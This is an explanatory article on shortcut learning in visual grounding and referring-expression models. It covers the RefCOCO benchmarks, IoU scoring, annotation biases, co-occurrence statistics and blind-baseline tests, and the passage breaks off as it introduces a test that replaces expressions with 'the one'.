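# Shortcut learning in visual grounding and referring-expression models

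## The grounding task and what counts as a shortcut

Visual grounding is the task of marking the part of an image, video or 3D scene that a phrase describes. Any system that acts on an object someone has named depends on it, such as a robot fetching one bottle from a fridge, a photo editor replacing the third car behind a fence, or a program clicking the right button on a screen. Most research uses still photographs and referring expressions, which are phrases meant to pick out one particular object. Scores on the standard benchmarks are now very high. *GroundAnything* (2026) lists 95.11 on RefCOCO for Qwen3.7-Max, a multimodal model (a large language model that also takes images as input).

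A model can earn part of its score on a grounding benchmark without working out what the phrase refers to. The rules and habits of the people who chose the photographs and wrote the phrases left regularities in the data, and a model can use these instead of the phrase. Researchers call this shortcut learning. It is hard to detect from the model's output because a correct guess based on these regularities produces the same box as a correct reading of the phrase.

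### The task and its score

A street photograph shows three men, a dog and a parked car. One man holds a red umbrella, another holds a black one, and the third has his hands in his pockets. The model receives the photograph with the expression "the man holding the red umbrella" and must return a region, either a box (a rectangle around the object) or a mask (the exact set of pixels the object covers). The target is the object that the dataset records as the right answer. The other two men are distractors, which are objects of the target's category in the same image. *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds the term hard distractor for one that matches part of the expression but not all of it, which here is the man with the black umbrella.

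The classic task assumes that every expression describes exactly one object. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit point out in *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Models* (2025) that this assumption often fails in real use, and newer versions of the task allow several targets or none.

Evaluators score a box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around the man with the red umbrella runs from 400 to 600 across the image and from 200 to 800 down it, on a grid of 1000 by 1000. Its area is 200 × 600 = 120,000. The model's box is slightly too far right and starts too low, running from 450 to 650 across and from 250 to 800 down, an area of 110,000. The boxes share a strip 150 wide and 550 high, or 82,500. Together they cover 120,000 + 110,000 − 82,500 = 147,500, so the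 IoU is 82,500 / 147,500, about 0.56. An exact box around the next man, running from 560 to 760 across, would share only 24,000 with the true box, for an IoU of about 0.11.

The usual score, Acc@0.5, is the share of test items whose predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. The sloppy box in the example passes and the neat box around the wrong man fails, so Acc@0.5 mostly measures whether the model chose the right object. For masks, IoU is the same ratio computed over pixels. Some training methods also use IoU as a reward, as *Annotations as Rollouts* (2026) does for boxes. Neither the test score nor this reward depends on how the model found the region.

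### The RefCOCO family

The field's three dominant benchmarks are RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg. All use photographs from COCO, a collection of more than 300,000 images in which annotators outlined individual objects from 80 common categories.

A group at the University of North Carolina collected RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ through a two-player game, the ReferItGame, which Yu, Poirson and colleagues (2016) describe in *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions*. The first player sees a photograph with one object outlined and writes a phrase for it. The second player sees the phrase and the photograph without the outline, and clicks on the object that the phrase seems to describe. If the click lands on the right object, both players score and swap roles; if not, they get a new photograph and object. Players could write any phrase for RefCOCO, but they could not use location words for RefCOCO+ because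 the group wanted descriptions of appearance that would not depend on the viewer's position.

Mao, Huang and colleagues (2015) introduced Google's RefCOCOg dataset in *Generation and Comprehension of Unambiguous Object Descriptions*. They selected objects whose boxes filled at least 5% of the image and that appeared with one to three others of the same type. A worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, described each object, and a different worker had to click on the object described. If the click missed, the team discarded the description and asked for a new one, repeating this up to three times. Workers were not playing a game or being rushed, and the instructions encouraged rich, natural descriptions, whereas the game had rewarded short ones.

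Yu and colleagues print expressions from all three sets for one giraffe in a photograph of three giraffes. "The spotted giraffe" would not identify it, since all the giraffes are spotted.

| Set | Expressions | Objects | Photographs | Average length | An expression for the giraffe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 142,209 | 50,000 | 19,994 | 3.61 words | "giraffe on left" |
| RefCOCO+ | 141,564 | 49,856 | 19,992 | 3.53 words | "giraffe with lowered head" |
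| RefCOCOg | 104,560 | 54,822 | 26,711 | 8.43 words | "an adult giraffe scratching its back with its horn" |

Published sizes for RefCOCOg differ. Yu and colleagues give 85,474 expressions, which *Referring Expression Comprehension* (Qiao, Deng and Wu, 2020) lists as the training portion, next to 9,536 for validation. *Grounding Referring Expressions in Images by Variational Context* (2017) gives the total of the two, 95,010, and reports having no access to the original test portion.

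The split between training and test data also matters. RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ keep all objects from one photograph in the same split and have two test sets, testA for photographs with several people and testB for photographs with several objects of other kinds. The original RefCOCOg split divides the data by object, so one giraffe can be in the training data and another from the same photograph in the test data. A later RefCOCOg split divides the data by photograph.

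### How models give their answer

Older models receive the photograph, the expression and a set of candidate boxes, compute a probability for each box and return the most probable one. The candidates are either COCO's own boxes, known as the true boxes, or the output of an object detector. In *Comprehension-guided referring expressions*, Luo and Shakhnarovich (2017) report that the same model scores 71.46% on RefCOCO testB with true boxes and 54.65% with detected ones. With true boxes the task is multiple choice, and a random pick is right fairly often.

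Current multimodal models mostly write the box as text. The prompt for RefCOCO in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) has the model locate every object that matches the description and give the coordinates in JSON, a plain-text data format. The model writes four whole numbers, commonly on a scale from 0 to 1000 whatever the size of the photograph. It gets no list of objects, so it has to find them as well as choose among them. To produce a mask, the system in *GenSeg-R1* (2026) writes a box and two points inside the object, and a separate segmentation model uses these to draw the outline. If nothing matches the expression, the system writes a "no target" answer. Multimodal models that are poor at coordinates can return to multiple choice, where a segmentation program draws numbered marks on the photograph and the model names a number.

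A faster design adds a small network that predicts all four coordinates in one step. Talha (2026), in *LOCUS*, tested both kinds of output on one model and averaged the results over the RefCOCO family. The small network scored slightly higher at Acc@0.5 (90.01 against 89.30) but clearly lower at Acc@0.9 (54.87 against 59.13), which requires nearly exact edges. Gains at strict thresholds are therefore weak evidence about shortcuts, since they mostly measure how tightly the box fits.

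### Three predictors

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as those of real use. In grounding, the simplest way to apply the definition is to ask how well one could do with less than the full input. Compare three predictors:

- an image-only predictor, which estimates P(box | image);
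- a category predictor, which estimates P(box | image, category of the target);
- a full-expression predictor, which estimates P(box | image, whole expression).

In the street photograph, COCO's categories cover seven objects: three men, two umbrellas, the dog and the car. A random pick is right one time in seven. Suppose the photograph comes from RefCOCOg, whose collection rule excludes objects that are the only one of their type. An image-only predictor trained on that set can learn to discard the dog and the car, which leaves five objects. The category predictor is told that the target is a person, which leaves three. If the annotators also asked about the man nearest the middle, say, half the time, it can pick him and be right half the time without using any words about umbrellas. Only one man matches the full expression.

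The accuracy of these predictors over a whole test set is the baseline for judging a model's score. If the best possible predictor that uses only the object category reaches 60% and a model reaches 90%, at least 30 points must come from something in the expression beyond the category. The model could have earned the other 60 by using every phrase or by using the category alone. If the category predictor reaches 85%, a score of 90% is weak evidence that the model worked out what the expressions refer to, but it doesn't show that the model failed to. Tests that change the input are needed to tell which is true.

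In *Visual Referring Expression Recognition*, Cirik, Morency and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2018) built versions of the image-only and category predictors for RefCOCOg, and the image-only one found the target about twice as often as a random pick. A test can also give more than the category but less than the full expression, for example by keeping all the words and scrambling their order. In a human study, *Words aren't enough, their order matters* by Akula, Gella and colleagues (2020) found that the words were enough without their order for 83.7% of RefCOCOg test items.

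### The regularities a model can use

A model can exploit some regularities without reading the expression. For example, it can learn the rules that determine which objects people ask about, such as the exclusion of the lone dog and the lone car. It can also learn where the target usually appears. A model that always marks the large figure in the middle of the photograph will often be right, and Qiao and colleagues note that choosing the salient foreground object beats random guessing by a wide margin on the real-photograph datasets.

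A third shortcut is memory. A model that saw a photograph in training may have learned which object the annotators referred to. This is a real possibility in the RefCOCO family because its three datasets use the same COCO images but were split separately. Talha found that 46.9% of the evaluation items refer to an object that appears in another set's training split, and most published models train on all three sets together. Talha cautions that lower scores on the remaining, unseen items do not by themselves show memorisation, because a model with no RefCOCO fine-tuning also scores lower on them.

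Other regularities involve only a small part of the expression. If an image contains one dog, the word "dog" is enough to find "the dog waiting by the kerb". RefCOCOg's requirement of at least two objects of the same type only partly prevents this, because COCO puts men, women and children in a single category, person. In a photograph of one man and one woman, each counts as the other's distractor, yet "woman" is enough to find "the woman in the green dress".

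Superfluous description has a similar effect. If the expression is "the tall man in a blue jacket and jeans with a red umbrella" and only one man has an umbrella, a model could find him by matching the word "umbrella" alone. Dong and colleagues call this a "grounding shortcut" and observe that it can make long expressions easier than short ones, since each extra detail is another clue that suffices by itself.

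The last kind is co-occurrence, the tendency of two things to appear together in a dataset more often than they would by chance. If nearly every training phrase that mentions a person and a horse refers to the rider, a model given "the man beside the horse" may mark the rider, even when the phrase refers to a groom standing on the ground. The model uses the words, but it relies on what they usually refer to together instead of the relation they state.

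### When a regularity is fair evidence

It would be wrong to call every use of such regularities a fault. People use them all the time. If someone looking at the street photograph says only "the man", a sensible listener assumes the prominent one. Mao and colleagues make room for this in their formula for choosing a box. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a phrase means a given box is proportional to the product of two terms:

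P(box | phrase, image) ∝ P(phrase | box, image) × P(box | image)

The second factor is the image-only predictor. They set it equal for all boxes, on the ground that their way of collecting the data made this approximately true, and added in a footnote that real applications should take it into account. (The image-only result of Cirik and colleagues suggests that the approximation was a rough one.)

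Some invented numbers show how the two factors ought to interact. Suppose that, from the image alone, the probability of being the target is 0.6 for the man in the middle, who has his hands in his pockets, 0.3 for the man with the black umbrella and 0.1 for the man with the red one. The phrase "the man" fits all three equally well, so the image-only probabilities decide the answer and the middle man is the most likely target. For "the man holding the red umbrella", suppose the probability that someone would use the phrase is 0.5 for the man it fits and 0.01 for each of the others. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.006 for the middle man, 0.003 for the man with the black umbrella and 0.05 for the man with the red one, who now has about an 85% chance of being the target. A model that still picks the middle man is giving too much weight to a pattern in the data when the phrase clearly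 identifies someone else. That is a fault wherever the model is used, even on a dataset where the middle man is usually the right answer.

A model can also go wrong by applying a regularity where it does not hold. A preference for prominent objects probably holds in most conversations. But the rule that the only object of its kind is never the target comes from how Mao and colleagues selected objects, and it would mislead a robot in a kitchen, where people often ask for the only kettle. Object size can mislead in the same way. Talha fine-tuned a model only on the RefCOCO family, where the median target fills 15.6% of the image, and tested it on photographs from another collection, where the median is 2.4%. Its Acc@0.5 there was 47.81, compared with 74.45 before fine-tuning.

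## How benchmark scenes and annotation rules create shortcuts

A short script can find most of these regularities in a dataset's annotation files before anyone runs a model. For the RefCOCO family, the files are COCO's list of every object in every photograph, with its category and box, and the list of expressions with their targets. Five counts are useful.

| Count | How to make it | What a model could do with it |
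|---|---|---|
| Target rate | For each category, the share of its objects that are targets | Ignore whole categories |
| Co-occurrence | For each pair of categories, the number of photographs that show both, against the number chance would give | Find an object by the company it keeps |
| Position by word | For each common word, the average box of the targets whose expressions contain it | Mark the word's usual place |
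| Distractors | For each target, the number of other objects of its category in the photograph | Read only the noun |
| Expression length | Words per expression, and the share of expressions with a location word, a relation or a negation | Match one or two words and skip the rest |

Regularities are best counted separately in the training and test portions. A model can rely on a regularity that holds in both without lowering its test score. If the regularity holds only in the training portion, relying on it lowers the score, so the score is a better guide to what the model can do.

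It also matters which copy of a dataset researchers use. *Visual Position Prompt for MLLM based Visual Grounding* (2025) lists 49,822 objects in 25,799 photographs for RefCOCOg. This is exactly 5,000 fewer objects than Mao and colleagues collected, probably because the original test portion is missing. Researchers should also check a few hundred items by eye, since Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit report wrong boxes and mismatched expressions in these benchmarks.

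### Which objects become targets

For RefCOCOg, Mao and colleagues selected an object only if the image contained two to four objects of its category and its box covered at least 5% of the image. This rule excludes a lone dog, a flock of ten sheep, and a giraffe far in the background. Categories that usually appear alone or in crowds are therefore almost never targets. Cirik and colleagues found that 43 of the 90 COCO categories were targets less than 1% of the times they appeared, which they give as a likely reason their image-only model did so well.

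(COCO's 80 categories carry numbers up to 90, with ten unused, so the 43 may include ten empty categories. That would leave 33 of 80, still about four in ten.)

The same files give a rough ceiling on the accuracy of any model that ignores the expression. Such a model returns the same box for every expression about a photograph, so it can be right about at most one target per photograph. If every target has about the same number of expressions, its best possible accuracy is the number of photographs divided by the number of targets. For RefCOCOg that is 26,711 / 54,822, or about 49%, and the image-only model of Cirik and colleagues was already fairly close at 41.1%. For RefCOCO it is 19,994 / 50,000, or 40%. A dataset with a single target in each photograph would have no such ceiling, and a model could in principle do very well on it without using the expressions. Anyone building a new benchmark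 can easily guard against this by describing several objects in each photograph, though this takes more annotation.

RefCOCO and RefCOCO+ have a looser rule. According to *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions*, each photograph had to contain at least two objects of the same category, with no upper limit. About half of the targets are people, so a model that always guesses "person" without using the expression gets the category right about half the time, and every time on testA, where the expressions describe people.

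### Objects that appear together

Take an invented collection of 10,000 photographs in which 500 show a surfboard, 3,500 show a person and 475 show both. If the two had nothing to do with each other, chance would put them together in 500 × 3,500 / 10,000 = 175 photographs. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) expresses the excess on a logarithmic scale:

PMI = log₂ [ P(both) / (P(surfboard) × P(person)) ] = log₂ (475 / 175) ≈ 1.44 bits

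A PMI of zero means that two objects appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and each additional bit doubles the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence. PMI is the same in both directions, but the dependence can differ. For example, 95% of the surfboard photographs show a person, while only 14% of the photographs of people show a surfboard. A model can therefore usually infer a person from a surfboard, but only rarely a surfboard from a person. An audit should list both percentages next to the PMI.

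PMI can also be very high for rare objects. In a set of 10,000 images, two objects that each appear only once, in the same image, have a PMI of log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, computed PMI over the captions of 400 million web images, keeping only words that appeared more than 10,000 times to limit noise from rare words.

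Suppose a model learns only from these photographs and their captions, and a caption contains the word "surfboard" whenever the photograph shows one. The model could take the word to mean the board alone or the whole surfer, person and board together. The 475 photographs with both a person and a board fit either meaning. So do the 3,025 photographs of people without a board, since they show no surfer and their captions lack the word. Only the 25 photographs of a board without a person distinguish the two meanings, so a model that learns the wrong one still matches the word to the picture in 95% of the cases where the word appears.

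Box annotations change this a great deal. If annotators draw a box around the board in all 500 photographs, a model that marks the whole surfer gets a poor IoU in 475 of them and soon learns to associate the word with the board instead.

A box specifies which region the model should return, but not which pixels it should use to find that region. A model can look for a person on a wave and mark the long flat object under their feet, and on this collection it will do nearly as well as one that recognises surfboards. It will miss a surfboard leaning against a garage wall, and given a man balancing on a plank, it may well mark the plank. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (2026) documents a similar failure in segmentation models, even though their training data gives the exact outline and label of every object. When the cues that usually accompany an object change, these models can still outline it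 coherently but mislabel it.

Referring expressions add a second kind of co-occurrence, between an expression's words and the role of each object it names. In expressions that name both a person and a horse, one is the target and the other helps locate it. It is quick to count how often each is the target. If the person is the target in 90 out of 100 of these expressions, a model that always marks the person will score 90% on them and fail on expressions like "the horse the man is leading".

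### Words that go with places

A word can also be correlated with a position in the image. In *Deconfounded Visual Grounding*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2021) examined a collection of grounding failures and noticed that their model tended to put its box near the middle of the image whenever the expression mentioned a sheep. They plotted the centres of the sheep targets in the training data and found that most were near the middle.

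They found similar biases for verbs and prepositions. People described as "standing" are usually in the centre of the image, perhaps because photographers focus on them, and the model favoured the centre for that word. Targets whose expressions contain "corner of" are mostly small, and the model drew its boxes too small for that phrase.

One can audit for this by computing the average box for each word and the spread around it. A more informative measure is the share of a word's test targets that overlap its average training box with an IoU of at least 0.5. This is the Acc@0.5 for that word if the average training box is always predicted, without looking at the image.

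Huang and colleagues explain the habit with a causal graph, in which an arrow from one node to another means that the first influences the second. The nodes are the image X, the expression R, the target's location L and an unobserved common cause G. G stands for whatever preferences shaped the dataset, such as a preference for pictures of horses on grass. X and R both point to L because locating the target correctly requires both. G points to X, R and L because it affects what the pictures show, what people write about them and where the target appears in the frame.

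A model trained in the ordinary way learns P(L | R, X), the probability of a location L given the expression R and the image X as they occur in the dataset. Huang and colleagues instead want P(L | do(R), X), where do(R) means setting the expression independently of G, a cause that R and L share. The two probabilities differ because holding the image fixed blocks G's influence on L through X, but not its direct influence on L.

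Some invented numbers show the effect, leaving the image aside. Say that half of a dataset's expressions go with close-ups, in which the target is central 90% of the time, and half with wide views, in which it is central 30% of the time. People like to photograph sheep close up, so 80% of the expressions with "sheep" go with close-ups. Then:

- in the dataset, P(central | sheep) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78;
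- after adjusting for the kind of photograph, P(central | do(sheep)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

The 18-point difference between the two comes from the way people photograph sheep. The adjustment needs the true value of G for every photograph. Nobody has those values, so Huang and colleagues propose estimating a substitute from the expressions.

The arrow from G to L is open to doubt. If an expression fits exactly one object, the image and the expression together determine which box is right, and photographers' habits don't affect it. The arrow makes better sense if L is the model's guess rather than the true location. *Causal-HalBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar graph for questions about objects, with the model's answer as the last node. On that reading, photographers' habits matter only to the extent that the model fails to work out the expression, so they should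 do most harm with difficult expressions and weak models. The failures that Huang and colleagues show come from a small model built on an object detector and trained on RefCOCO+ or RefCOCOg. They aren't evidence that a large multimodal model, trained on far more varied pictures, also puts sheep in the middle.

Location words differ because they are part of what the speaker means. A model can legitimately use "left" to find the target of "giraffe on left", but it then doesn't have to compare the giraffes. RefCOCO+ bans location words, and an error analysis in *SPiXSeg* (2026) suggests how much this matters. The paper describes a segmentation system built on the multimodal model InternVL2.5-8B and measures its errors in cIoU, which pools the overlap of predicted and true masks over a whole test set. Marking the wrong object or missing the right one lowers the system's score by an average of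 3.9 points across the RefCOCO family. The loss from wrong objects is largest on RefCOCO+ testB, at 10.8 points. TestB also consists of objects other than people, so the ban on location words may not explain all of the difference.

### Distractors and expression length

Dong and colleagues computed the remaining statistics for the validation and test portions of the RefCOCO family and for their own benchmark, Ref-Adv 2026.

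| Dataset | Words per expression | Distractors per image | Expressions with a negation | Target size (square root of area, in pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 3.6 | 3.99 | 0.99% | 105–607 |
| RefCOCO+ | 3.6 | 3.96 | 3.36% | 105–607 |
| RefCOCOg | 8.4 | 1.64 | 1.41% | 83–610 |
| Ref-Adv 2026 | 11.5 | 4.01 | 21.25% | 30–607 |

Ref-Adv 2026 says that most cases in the RefCOCO family have only one distractor, but its table gives RefCOCO an average of 3.99, practically the same as Ref-Adv, which was built to be harder. Both can be true, because RefCOCO has no upper limit on objects of one kind and a minority of crowded photographs can raise the average. If 60 photographs out of 100 had one distractor and the other 40 had 8.5 on average, the mean would be 4.0. *Modeling Context in Referring Expressions* reports nearly the same averages, 3.9 "same-type objects" per image for RefCOCO and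 1.63 for RefCOCOg. (These counts must exclude the target, because RefCOCOg requires at least two objects of a kind.) Unlike in RefCOCO, every target in Ref-Adv 2026 has at least two distractors.

An audit should therefore report the whole distribution of distractor counts rather than the average. For shortcuts, the relevant figure is how often the category predictor would be right if it had the true boxes and picked at random among the objects of the target's category. In the invented 60/40 mixture, this rate is at least 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/9.5, or about 34%, whereas a calculation from the average of 3.99 distractors gives only one in five. For RefCOCOg, the average of 1.64 distractors does give a usable lower bound of 1 / 2.64, or 38%. Dong and colleagues also found that the accuracy of a Qwen model on the RefCOCO family falls as the number of distractors rises, so a benchmark's overall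 score depends heavily on its share of photographs with a single distractor.

The number of distractors limits how many details a model needs from an expression, however long the expression is. If an expression identifies its target correctly, each distractor fails to fit at least one of its details, so one such detail per distractor is enough to single out the target. With two distractors, a model never needs more than two details beyond the noun. RefCOCOg's expressions are more than twice as long as RefCOCO's, but they usually have only one or two distractors to exclude. Much of the extra language is therefore redundant, and a model can ignore a good deal of it and still pick the right object.

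A benchmark also reveals little about how models handle a feature that few of its expressions contain. Only 0.99% of RefCOCO's expressions contain a negation, so a model that ignored negation would lose at most one point there, less than the gap between many published systems. On Ref-Adv 2026, the same model could lose up to 21 points. The same limit applies to relations, colours and ordinals ("second from the left"), so it is worth counting the expressions that test any ability a paper claims to have measured.

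### Does co-occurrence predict a model's errors?

Counting how often a regularity appears in a benchmark shows that a model could use it, but not whether it does. The most precise evidence on whether models use such regularities comes from models that name objects or answer questions about an image without marking anything in it.

Qu and Xie tested a version of CLIP trained on the 400 million captioned images for which they had computed PMI. CLIP learns to match images with captions and often serves as the image-processing part of a multimodal model. They chose pairs of things across the whole range of PMI, including pairs that never appear together in the captions, and used an image generator to make 200,000 pictures, one for each pair. CLIP then had to name one of the two things in each picture. Its accuracy rose with the PMI of the pair (a correlation of 0.97) and was 14 percentage points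 higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%.

The correlation must be between PMI and the average accuracy of groups of pictures, because single answers are either right or wrong and could not correlate so strongly with PMI when the accuracy gap is 14 points. PMI therefore predicts which kinds of picture are harder, but little about any single picture. The generated pictures are also a weakness, since the generator may draw unusual pairs badly. Qu and Xie partly addressed this by pasting a small image of a second object onto real photographs. The correlation fell to 0.75, and the gap was 10 points. Making CLIP larger hardly reduced the gap on the generated pictures, which was 14.8 points for the smallest model they tested and 13.4 for the largest.

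The effect also appears in LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal model built on CLIP. On open-ended questions about photographs, its accuracy was 15 points higher for questions whose words most often appear together than for those whose words seldom do, with a correlation of 0.62. Qu and Xie also argue that LLaVA leans towards "yes" when the words of a question often appear together, whatever the picture shows. The evidence for this is weaker, because the correlation they report (0.77) covers only questions to which "yes" is the right answer, where a bias towards "yes" can't be distinguished from better recognition.

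Questions about absent objects can help show whether a model relies on the image or on which objects usually appear together. In *When Prompts Override Vision*, Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026) ranked the objects missing from each COCO photograph by their total pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the objects present. For a baseball scene, the top candidate was a baseball cap, while a randomly chosen absent object was a statue. They asked four multimodal models whether each object was there. When the candidates came from COCO's own object labels, Qwen2-VL-7B answered correctly for 86.8% of the plausible absent objects, 8.4 points below its average for present and random objects. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered correctly for 54.6%, a drop of 38.4 points.

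Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. The "absent" labels came from an object detector and a second multimodal model, and a baseball scene is much more likely to contain a small cap that both missed than a statue that both missed. Such labeling mistakes seem unlikely to account for a 38-point drop, especially since Qwen2-VL had a far smaller drop on the same questions.

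Other studies edit pictures to separate objects that usually appear together. In *ReactBench*, Zhou, Jia and colleagues (2026) selected pairs that often co-occur in a large annotated collection, erased one of the two, such as a skateboard's wheels, and asked about it. Qwen3.5-27B answered 48.0% of these questions correctly, against 79.9% for questions about the differences between two versions of a photograph. Many of the questions assume that the erased object is present, for instance by asking what the wheels are made of, so the low score doesn't separate reliance on co-occurrence from a tendency to accept what the question implies. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a base model declared an object present in 56 to 65% of test pictures that contained only its usual surroundings or cues.

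Xu and colleagues edited pictures in the opposite way, replacing an object with one that rarely appears with its neighbour and asking about the unchanged neighbour. Accuracy on the neighbour fell by 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 8.1 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with seven other models in between. These drops are modest compared with those for absent objects. They are also upper estimates in one respect, because the main comparison has no control that swaps in another common companion, so any damage from the editing counts as an effect of co-occurrence. Models did worse on the replacement objects, failing to recognise between 6.8% and 29.3% of them, depending on the model.

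Relations matter most for grounding because they may be the only difference between two expressions, as in "the man beside the horse" and "the man on the horse." Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed that LLaVA-1.5 more often reports an absent relation when it frequently occurs alongside one that is present. For example, a man swinging a bat is usually also standing in dirt. In one case, the model described a woman who was only holding a hair dryer as drying her hair.

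Researchers traced part of the problem to COCO's 591,753 captions, which many multimodal models have learned from. The captions contain 2.1 million words for objects and 0.76 million for relations. Of these captions, 97,522 mention no relation, while only 419 mention no object.

Wu and colleagues also drew coloured boxes around two objects and asked whether a given relation held between them. This task is close to grounding, but the regions are given and the model only has to check the relation. Four models scored between 52 and 59%, where chance is 50%, although they could usually name the object in a box. LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" to 92% of the questions, and a model that agrees with nearly everything scores about 50% whether or not it understands relations. The results show that these 2023 models couldn't do the task, but not how much of the failure is due to co-occurrence.

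How far these findings apply to grounding depends on the kind of error. A false "yes" about an absent object cannot hurt scores on the classic benchmarks, where every expression has a target, but it is a serious fault when a user asks for something that isn't there. Trouble recognising an object alongside things it rarely appears with, which Qu and Xie, and Xu and colleagues, measured, should carry over more directly, because a grounding model has to recognise the board by the garage wall before it can mark it. The results on relations matter for expressions in which only a relation separates the target from its distractors.

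*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) sorts 124 misleading associations that multimodal models had learned. Object co-occurrence accounts for 33.1% of them, as when a model labels a person walking with ski poles as skiing. In another 37.1%, the model answered about the most prominent thing in the picture, which is another form of the image-only habit.

None of these studies plots Acc@0.5 against co-occurrence, but anyone with a test set and a model's predictions can do so by computing the average PMI between each target's category and the other categories in the photograph, using counts from the training data, and comparing accuracy in the lowest and highest tenths. The comparison should be made within groups of similar target size and equal numbers of distractors. Objects that appear in unusual contexts are often also small or half hidden, so without this control a model that is poor at detecting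 such objects would look like one that relies on context.

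## Testing with the expression or the scene withheld

Researchers measure how well a model can score on a benchmark through shortcuts by removing one of its two inputs and testing it on the other, which is called a blind baseline. Without the expression, the model has to choose an object from the image alone. Without the scene, it has to guess a location from the words alone, such as the middle of the frame for a sheep. The model can't work out what the expression refers to in either case, so any score above chance comes from patterns in the dataset or from model biases that happen to match them.

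### Running the test

In a blind test, researchers remove the expression or the scene, score the model on the usual test items with the usual measure, and report the result alongside the chance score and the full model's score. Most of the disagreement between published blind tests comes from differences in how researchers removed the input.

One way to withhold the expression or the scene is to train a new model that never receives it. This model can learn every regularity in the remaining input, so its score describes the dataset, but it doesn't show that the full model uses the same regularities. The other way is to train a model on both inputs and blank one only at test time. The score then describes that model's default behaviour, but it can be too low because a model that was never trained on empty expressions may return nonsense.

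Retraining a large multimodal model is expensive, so most recent tests only blank the input. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that such tests can miss shortcuts. They study question answering, where the model replies in words or numbers and does not mark a region. They gave Qwen2-7B, a language model with no vision, only the text of each question and its answer options. It scored 24.2% on MMStar, whose designers filtered out questions that language models could answer without the picture, and 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, which asks about the layout of filmed rooms. Chance is about 25%, so this test reveals no shortcut in either benchmark.

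Brown and colleagues then split each test set into five parts, trained the same text-only model on four of them and scored it on the fifth, rotating until every question had a score. Training raised the model's score by 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench, including 21.9 on VSI-Bench's numerical questions. Over half of that benchmark's counting questions have the answer "2". A model under evaluation would not normally train on test answers, but it may well train on data from the same source. When the team fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions built from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

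A high blind score can also come from what a model learned in pretraining rather than from patterns in the test set. GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a knowledge-heavy benchmark, without the image. Training Qwen2-7B on the other parts of MMMU changed its score by only −0.7 points, so pretraining is the likelier source of GPT-4o's score.

The same rotation would work for grounding, with an image-only model in place of the text-only one. All the expressions for one photograph would have to stay in the same part, because otherwise the model could memorise the photograph's target in training and then be tested on it.

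The chance level depends on how the model gives its answer. If it chooses from a list of boxes, chance is the average, over the test examples, of one divided by the number of boxes. If it writes its own coordinates, a random rectangle almost never reaches an IoU of 0.5, so beating chance means little. A better comparison is then a simple rule, such as marking the largest object or picking at random among the objects of the target's category.

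### The image-only model and the Neural Sieves

In 2018, Cirik and colleagues ran the best-known blind test of grounding. They used RefCOCOg, split so that no photograph appeared in both the training and test data, and supplied COCO's ground-truth boxes as candidates. Their main model, CMN, was among the strongest at the time and breaks an expression into a target, a second object and the relation between them. They trained it from scratch twice, once normally and once with every expression deleted from both the training and test data.

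They also built two much simpler networks, called Neural Sieves because each one filters the list of candidates. The first receives no expression and uses a single learned matrix to score each box from its visual features and five numbers for its position and size. The second receives the expression but only predicts whether the object in each box belongs to the target's category. Together, they select the boxes predicted to match that category and rank them by how target-like they look.

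The measure is precision at k, the share of test items for which the target is among the model's k highest-ranked boxes. At k = 1 it is ordinary accuracy.

| Model | What it receives besides the boxes | Top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pick | Nothing | 20.4% | 40.3% | 55.7% |
| First sieve | Image | 40.1% | 71.2% | 86.6% |
| Image-only CMN | Image | 41.1% | 73.1% | 88.5% |
| Both sieves | Image, and the category inferred from the expression | 48.8% | 84.2% | 95.3% |
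| Full CMN | Image and whole expression | 70.5% | 92.6% | 97.9% |

Readers sometimes see two top-2 scores, 71.2% and 73.1%, for what looks like the same experiment. The 71.2% in the paper's abstract is the first sieve's score. The 73.1% comes from CMN, a larger network, trained on the same task without expressions.

The image-only model's top-2 score of 73.1% is less damning than it sounds, because two random guesses are already right 40.3% of the time. The paper remarks that this score beats the full model's top-1 score of 70.5%, but that compares two guesses with one. With two guesses, the full model scores 92.6%. The image-only model also seems closer to the full model as k increases. It covers 41% of the distance between a random pick and the full model at top 1 (20.7 of 50.1 points), 63% at top 2, and 78% at top 3.

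RefCOCOg's small number of distractors helps explain the rise. There are 1.64 per target on average, so a predictor that had the right category and picked two of its objects at random would include the target at least 2 / 2.64 = 76% of the time. The sieves' 84.2% is therefore not far above what the noun alone would give. The hard part of the task is telling the target from the distractors, and top-2 accuracy mostly doesn't penalize failing to do so.

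The top-1 results are the ones to rely on, and they support a more moderate conclusion than the one in the abstract. The image-only model is twice as accurate as a random pick, but the full model scores 21.7 points more than the two sieves, so it gets more from the expression than a rough idea of the category. Some of that gap may still come from category information, because the second sieve sometimes infers the category wrongly.

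### Replacing every expression with "the one"

Models that output coordinates directly get no list of candidates, so to score without the expression they have to find an object as well as choose it. Dong and colleagues tested two of these models by replacing every expression with "the one" and leaving the photograph unchanged, and measured Acc@0.5.

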